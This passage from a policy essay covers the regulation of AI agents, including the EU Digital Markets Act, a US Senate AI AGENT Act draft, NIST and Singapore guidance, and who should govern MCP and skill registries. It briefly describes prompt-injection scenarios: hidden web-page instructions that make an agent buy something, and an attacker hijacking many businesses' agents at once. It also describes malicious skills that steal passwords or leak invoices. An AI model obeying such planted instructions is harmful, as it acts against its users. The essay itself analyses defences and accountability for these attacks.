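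The Act lists the kinds of service it covers, including search engines, operating systems, web browsers, messaging, online marketplaces and virtual assistants. The list doesn't name AI agents as a separate category. A large agent service might count as a virtual assistant, but the Commission would have to designate it before the Act's obligations applied.

So far, the Act affects AI mainly through services already on the list. The maker of a designated operating system must let rivals use the same features that its own services use, though it may take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should do this on Android for AI services that compete with its assistant, Gemini.

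The Act lets shoppers authorise someone else to receive their data from a designated platform, which could allow an agent to read their order history but not to buy anything. It doesn't give them a general right to use an agent on Amazon. Its messaging rules concern people who use different messaging services, which may be why the Commission used ordinary competition law in the case of the rival assistants on WhatsApp.

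Enforcement can be slow even where the Act clearly applies. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) cites Meta and Apple as evidence that the Act's rules on working with rivals' products have been hard to enforce.

### The AI AGENT Act, step by step

The American proposal goes further. Senator Mark Warner released it as a draft in June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that it is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee. Under the June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), an agent would get access to a platform as follows:

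1. **Delegation.** A user chooses a "custodial user agent" and authorises it to shop, post or change settings on a large online platform. A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.
2. **Registration.** The agent's provider registers with the FTC before the agent uses the platform. The FTC may accept the provider's own statement that it meets the rules. The FTC or a certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
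3. **Equal access.** The platform provides an interface on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If its own agent has a connection to the platform, rivals get an equivalent one. The platform can limit heavy use or charge for it, but only in proportion to its costs and risks.
4. **Refusal.** The platform can reject an agent that fails its published security standards. It has to report the reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider can appeal to the FTC.
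5. **Revocation.** The user can withdraw permission at any time. The platform can block an agent that is unregistered, that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", or whose user has withdrawn consent. The FTC can remove a provider from its register.

The draft also gives agents duties of loyalty and care towards their users. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, use the user's data for advertising or go against the user's reasonable expectations. It must keep records that the user can see. Users can't waive these duties. The FTC would enforce them and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

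An agent can prove good behaviour through certification. An independent body would publish standards and assess agents periodically, and regulators would presume that a certified agent complies unless someone showed otherwise. The body would not be allowed to get most of its revenue from any single agent provider or platform. But it could still get all of its revenue from agent providers as a group, so it would have much the same reason to be lenient as TRUSTe had.

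The draft does well on several of the tests for telling protective rules from exclusionary ones. Platforms would have to publish their standards, treat rivals' agents like their own and explain refusals to an outside body. The draft does less well on speed, because it sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal and the agent can stay locked out while the appeal is pending.

Registration may also be weak evidence that an agent is safe. The draft doesn't clearly require an agent to wait for the FTC's evaluation, so an agent could apparently start work based only on its provider's claims and run for six months before anyone assessed it. Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes a registry for "trusted AI agents", but "trusted" is a generous word when companies might join by vouching for themselves. The draft also counts someone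 who runs an agent only for personal use as a provider, so a hobbyist would have to register with a federal agency.

### What the bill leaves unsettled

The bill doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill doesn't determine when the agent's booking binds the user, or how the hotel, platform, user and agent's provider should share the loss. It also doesn't settle what happens if a seller hides instructions on a web page that make the agent buy something.

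The bill also doesn't deal with agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. Under the bill, agents would come in through what Davis Wright Tremaine calls a separate "door". Once that door exists, Amazon might argue that it should be free to block agents that use the ordinary one.

The duties of loyalty do little to protect third parties. The draft forbids foreseeable harm "to the user", so an agent could send misleading emails to strangers for a salesman and still comply. The platform could block the agent only after repeated fraud or for breaking the platform's security standards. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that would fill this gap. The proposal would require agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions, even if these served their users.

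The draft has no provision specifically about tool marketplaces, but one clause could affect them. It bars an agent from passing its authority to another company's AI system, or to any other "entity", without the user's express and specific permission, and the recipient takes on the same duties. If calling an outside MCP server counts as passing on authority, the agent would need the user's permission for each server, and the server's publisher would owe the user a duty of loyalty. The FTC would have to decide whether the clause covers such calls. A broad reading would in theory protect users from tools like postmark-mcp, but it would probably also produce many more approval prompts.

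Goodman doubts that the technology is ready. Investigators would need reliable records of why an agent acted, and models' explanations of their own reasoning aren't reliable enough. She also points out that an agent's honest mistake about what its user wants could look just like favouritism towards its maker. Finally, she is concerned that an FTC that controls the register of agents may be less independent than the bill assumes, because in 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

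### Standards from NIST and guidance from Singapore

The bill would give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to find or write technical standards for agents. The standards would cover how an agent proves its identity and registration, how a user can withdraw permission with immediate effect, and how to keep records that others can audit.

In February 2026, NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative and published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling their access, possibly using MCP and OAuth. This work could help an email provider distinguish the invoice agent from the bookkeeper and give the agent fewer permissions. It doesn't set rules for how marketplaces should vet tools, and companies don't have to follow NIST's standards unless a law or contract requires it.

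Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, deals more directly with outside tools. It advises organisations to limit which tools an agent can use, to connect only to MCP servers on a trusted list, and to agree with their suppliers who is responsible for what. This advice is sensible, but it is voluntary and mostly meant for organisations that use agents. A five-person firm would still have to work out which servers to trust.

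Technical standards also can't settle who is legally responsible for an agent's actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that today's protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. The paper proposes registering each agent to an identified person or company.

### Who could the firm sue over the invoice skill?

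Suppose the finance firm and its supplier are both in the EU, and the developer uploaded the invoice skill to ClawHub from a GitHub repository. National laws differ, so the table gives only the likely legal position.

| | Could the firm recover its losses? | What could an EU court or authority order? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes if the leak was deliberate; less likely if it was a mistake in a free skill | Withdraw the skill |
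| ClawHub | Only if it knew about the skill and left it up | Remove the listing |
| GitHub | Only if it knew about the code and left it up | Take down the repository |
| Maker of the agent application | Possibly, if the application should have asked before sending the attachment | Perhaps block the skill in its own application |
| Email provider | Very unlikely, since it carried out a request from an authorised account | Hand over records |

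The developer is the obvious person to sue, but the firm may not be able to find them. The Digital Services Act sets conditions for orders that require a host to identify a user, and these orders cover only information the host has already collected. If ClawHub has collected only the developer's GitHub username, that is all it would have to provide.

ClawHub would probably owe nothing, because the firm installed the skill before anyone complained about it, when ClawHub was still protected. If the supplier had sent ClawHub a clear report on Monday and a second firm had installed the skill on Friday, ClawHub might have lost its protection by then. The second firm would still need a claim under national law, such as negligence, because losing the protection doesn't by itself make a host liable.

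The new product liability rules wouldn't help either firm, because companies can't claim under them.

The supplier's easiest claim is against the finance firm, especially if their contract requires the firm to keep documents confidential. The firm is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent. Frankfurt Kurnit recounts that a Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own false statements. In California, a law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That would apply to the firm, which used the agent, but might not apply to a marketplace that only listed the skill.

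Orders to remove the skill are easier to get in the EU than in the United States. The power to order removal comes from national or other EU law, and the Digital Services Act requires the order to give reasons and identify the exact content. In the US, Section 230 can block even a removal order. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's highest court overturned an order requiring the review site Yelp to remove reviews that a lower court had found defamatory. This difference may matter little for malware, which marketplaces usually remove without a court order.

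An order to ClawHub wouldn't bind SkillsMP, so the supplier would have to report any listing there separately. The firm would still have to delete the bookkeeper's copy.

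## Who should run the registries?

A foundation is probably the best owner for a shared catalogue, provided that companies build stricter catalogues on top of it and a public body monitors how it handles harmful tools. A foundation already owns the official MCP Registry, and companies already build stricter catalogues on it, but only a handful of people run it.

The alternatives are a directory that belongs to one company, a network that nobody owns, and a registry that a government runs or supervises.

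| | One company's directory | Foundation's catalogue with stricter ones on top | No central operator | Public or publicly supervised registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | The company | Maintainers set light rules, and each stricter catalogue adds its own | The software's designers, then each operator in the network | A legislature or agency |
| Who can remove a tool? | The company, for any reason | Maintainers, for a few reasons; other catalogues, from their own lists | Each operator, from its own computers only | The agency, for reasons set in law |
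| Who pays? | The company | Member companies and volunteers | Each operator | Taxpayers, or publishers through fees |
| How fast can it stop a harmful tool? | Within hours, if it also makes the agent application | Within hours at the centre, but possibly much later elsewhere | Nobody can stop it everywhere | Slowly, unless the law grants emergency powers |
| What if the operator fails? | Every listing may disappear | Other catalogues still have copies | Other operators still have copies | The government has to replace it |
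| What if someone captures it? | Developers can only leave | Others can copy the data and start again | Each operator can ignore the captured ones | Only courts or voters can correct it |

### One company's directory

Anthropic writes the rules for its own directory, reviews developers' submissions and pays for the work. Because it charges developers nothing, it has less reason to approve a bad tool than a certifier that depends on publishers' fees. It says the directory is "not pay-to-play and never will be" and promises everyone the same review process, with no faster track for favoured developers.

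Developers have little protection if Anthropic changes its mind about them, because its directory terms let it remove software at any time and for any reason, without liability to the developer. OpenAI's guidelines let it remove an approved plugin if the publisher doesn't answer its messages promptly, so a hobbyist who is away on holiday could lose a listing.

This freedom also lets companies act quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI make agent applications too, so either could delist a skill that steals passwords and block it in its own application the same afternoon. But either could also remove a competitor's tool just as fast. And if a company loses interest and closes its directory, developers lose the users they had there, as they did when OpenAI closed ChatGPT's first plugin store.

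### Who controls the Agentic AI Foundation?

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. A lot of software now depends on how well this arrangement works. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that developers downloaded MCP's programming kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November.

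The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets, new members and new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) project's announcement of the move. Large companies hold most of the guaranteed influence. The foundation's membership page lists eight Platinum places, all taken, which cost $350,000 each and come with a board seat. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect shared representatives. Governments, universities and non-profits can join free but have no vote.

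The same eight companies each appoint one member of the committee that reviews new projects, though the Agentic AI Foundation records its meetings and lets anyone watch. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) counted 190 members in May, including government agencies and national laboratories. If they joined for free, they can attend meetings and propose working groups but can't outvote anyone.

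The Model Context Protocol (MCP) itself is governed differently. According to its governance page, companies have no reserved places, and maintainers who change jobs keep their roles. The two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision by other maintainers, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers who steer the project. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, but two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and a Linux Foundation company must approve them.

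In a statement from the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), its technology chief, Manik Surtani, describes the foundation as having "no single company controlling the outcome". This is a fair description of the board but is less convincing for MCP, because Soria Parra works for Anthropic. OpenAI's Nick Cooper is also both a board member and an MCP Core Maintainer, according to the foundation's *Governing Board* page. None of this shows that either company has misused its position, and a project with a clear leader can act quickly. The licence also allows anyone who objects to copy the code and start a rival version.

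A working group runs the registry from day to day. Under the charter that the Model Context Protocol project adopted in April, people from two companies, PulseMCP and Stacklok, lead the group. It then had two other members, and people from Anthropic and GitHub had stepped back. The group meets for half an hour a week. It aims to keep the registry online 99.9% of the time, which would allow about nine hours of downtime a year, but nobody had yet taken charge of automating the monitoring. The project does not promise other catalogues that the registry will stay online or that its data will survive.

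Publishers can appeal a removal through the registry's GitHub page, but the Model Context Protocol project's moderation policy mentions no outside body that could overrule the maintainers.

### What stays with the companies that install tools

Anthropic transferred a second standard, Agent Skills, to the foundation on 22 October 2026. The transfer covered the standard's name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). More than 70 agent platforms use the standard. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain it as individuals, with Soria Parra as one of two leads.

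The foundation therefore controls what counts as a valid skill, but not which skills people can get, because the transfer didn't include a marketplace or any agent application. If a skill steals passwords, the foundation can't remove it from ClawHub or stop Claude from loading it. It could use the standard to make skills safer, for example by requiring them to declare what they access, but applications would still have to enforce the declaration. Anthropic has proposed that the project's roadmap include security guidance for people who write and install skills.

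MCP divides the work in a similar way. The project uses the term "sub-registry" for a stricter catalogue that copies entries from the official registry and offers them to applications in the same technical format. A sub-registry can leave out servers, add private ones and attach its own ratings or scan results to an entry. It labels these additions with its own name, so applications can identify their source.

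Anthropic runs one of these catalogues. Its *MCP Subregistry Server* describes the catalogue as one that may mirror or extend the official registry, and suggests that organisations might run their own. Whether an employer can enforce its catalogue depends on the application. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, can refuse to run any server missing from the employer's catalogue. In November 2025, GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* reported that another Microsoft program, Visual Studio, could display the catalogue but not yet block unlisted servers.

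This division of labour saves effort because publishers prove control of their name once, rather than separately to each marketplace. It also limits the damage if the official registry shuts down. Sub-registries would still have their copies, and another organisation could build a replacement from the open-source code, though this would take some work because the maintainers say they didn't design the code for others to run.

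The main weakness is that each party can assume another is doing the checking, because the official registry doesn't require sub-registries to do any.

The foundation could change this by setting conditions on the use of what it owns. For example, it could let a marketplace display the Agent Skills logo only if the marketplace removes confirmed malware within a day of being notified. A marketplace could still copy skills without displaying the logo, so this would work best on companies that care about their reputation. Those companies probably need the least pressure, but users could hold them to a written deadline.

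On 8 December 2026 another foundation, Eclipse, launched a test version of a registry where organisations publish which tools they have approved, so that others can reuse their decisions. IT Business Net's *Eclipse Foundation launches vendor-neutral AI Registry to bring transparency and trust* (2026) reports that the registry began with over 1,500 items, including MCP servers and skills. The finance team with the invoice skill could accept only tools that its accounting firm had approved.

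Approvals may not transfer well, though. A bank might approve a server because the bank runs it in isolation with no access to customer data, while the finance team would connect the same server to a live mailbox. Organisations also gain little by publishing approvals, and they risk blame if an approved tool later turns malicious.

### A directory with no central operator

The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service is designed to work without a central owner. It lists agents and can also take in entries for MCP servers. Singh and colleagues describe how it works, which for an invoice agent would go roughly like this:

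1. The developer writes a record of what the agent can do and what it needs, and signs it.
2. The record gets a fingerprint calculated from its contents, which serves as its permanent name. Any compatible storage service can hold a copy.
3. Computers across the network share an index. It links skills such as invoice matching to the fingerprints of suitable records, and each fingerprint to the places that hold a copy.
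4. A customer's software searches the index, fetches the matching records, checks the signatures and chooses an agent.

No central office decides who may publish. A storage service can't secretly change the record, because the fingerprint would no longer match. If one service closes, the customer can get an identical copy from another.

But no central office can remove anything either. If the invoice agent turns out to steal passwords, one operator can delete its copy of the agent's record while others keep offering theirs. The fingerprint would help operators find exact copies, and they could agree on a shared block list. Someone would then have to decide what goes on the list, which is the job a central registry does now.

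Even this design has central points. It uses Sigstore for signatures, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that Sigstore relies on a partly centralised source of trust. They suggest also recording signatures on a blockchain. Operators can also connect only to computers on an approved list. This reduces attacks, but a company left off every major operator's list would be hard to find.

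### Chaffer's case for protocols over registries

The case for decentralisation is that a few registries could become too powerful. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer warns that if agents need central registries to prove their identity and trustworthiness, their ability to act will depend on "a handful of gatekeeping institutions". Chaffer proposes putting identity and reputation into open protocols instead, so that agents could carry their credentials between services.

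Chaffer doesn't want agents to be anonymous. Chaffer accepts that Amazon had real security concerns about Perplexity's shopping agent, and proposes "Know Your Agent" standards, modelled loosely on banks' identity checks, that would establish which agent is acting, who authorised it and within what limits, and keep records of what it did. The user would decide whom the agent acts for, and the platform would still decide where it may act.

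The strongest objection is that protocols need gatekeepers too. MCP is an open protocol, but two people have the final say over it. A portable credential is useful only if the receiving website's operator trusts the issuer. A protocol also can't determine whether an instruction to upload an invoice makes sense. A person or a detector has to do that, and somebody has to decide what to do next.

Chaffer partly anticipates this objection by calling for open forums in which the people affected help write the rules. The Agentic AI Foundation doesn't yet meet that standard, because consumer groups that join for free can't vote.

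Portable credentials would still limit registries' power. A developer wrongly removed from a registry could take a verified identity and track record elsewhere instead of starting over. Decentralised records therefore make more sense as a backup to a central catalogue than as a replacement for one.

### Should governments provide a registry?

Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies will build most of what agents need. Users prefer agents that they can control and that work with other services, so companies have good reason to provide permissions, undo functions and ways for agents to identify themselves.

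Chan thinks government is clearly needed for only one task, giving access to systems that verify official identity documents. This would help registries because a publisher could prove its legal identity instead of just its control of a GitHub account.

Chan also sees a stronger case for government involvement where a failure could spread widely. Suppose several businesses manage their stock with the same company's agent. An attacker could hide instructions on one supplier's website and hijack all of those agents at once. Few customers choose an agent with that danger in mind, so companies have less reason to prevent it. Chan recommends that governments monitor this risk and problems such as favouritism towards certain agents, and step in further only if private infrastructure proves inadequate.

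A government registry could have its own problems. Chan notes that governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems, that users may fear surveillance or censorship, and that lobbying could weaken the result. A government that could delete tools might also delete software that helps its critics communicate privately. A government registry could also be slow. The US Senate's AI AGENT Act would give the Federal Trade Commission 180 days to evaluate an agent's registration, while Vercel and GitHub removed the cloned skills within 12 hours of hearing about them.

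The best reply to Chan is that some of the evidence already exists. Chan wrote that it wasn't yet clear whether infrastructure providers would favour certain agents, but Meta has since kept its own assistant on WhatsApp while banning rivals. ClawHub and skills.sh both distributed malicious skills to users who had no easy way to compare marketplaces' security. Third parties have even less influence because they aren't customers. Waiting can also allow serious harm before rules are in place. Chan's own examples from finance, a council that monitors risks across the system and standard rules for halting trading, came only after the crashes of 2008 and 1987 respectively.

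This is a good argument for public supervision but a weaker one for a state-run catalogue. A public body could do the jobs that private registries neglect without deciding which tools people may install. It could take reports from people who, like the supplier, don't know which skill caused the harm, and send fingerprints of confirmed malware to every registry and maker of agent applications. It could also publish how long each took to act. In an emergency, it might order a tool blocked for a few days, and a court could review the order.

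The foundation could improve its own registry without waiting for a government. Having someone on duty at all hours to act on malware reports takes about five full-time people, allowing for holidays. At $60,000 each, the illustrative salary used earlier for reviewers, they would cost $300,000 a year, which is less than a single Platinum member pays.
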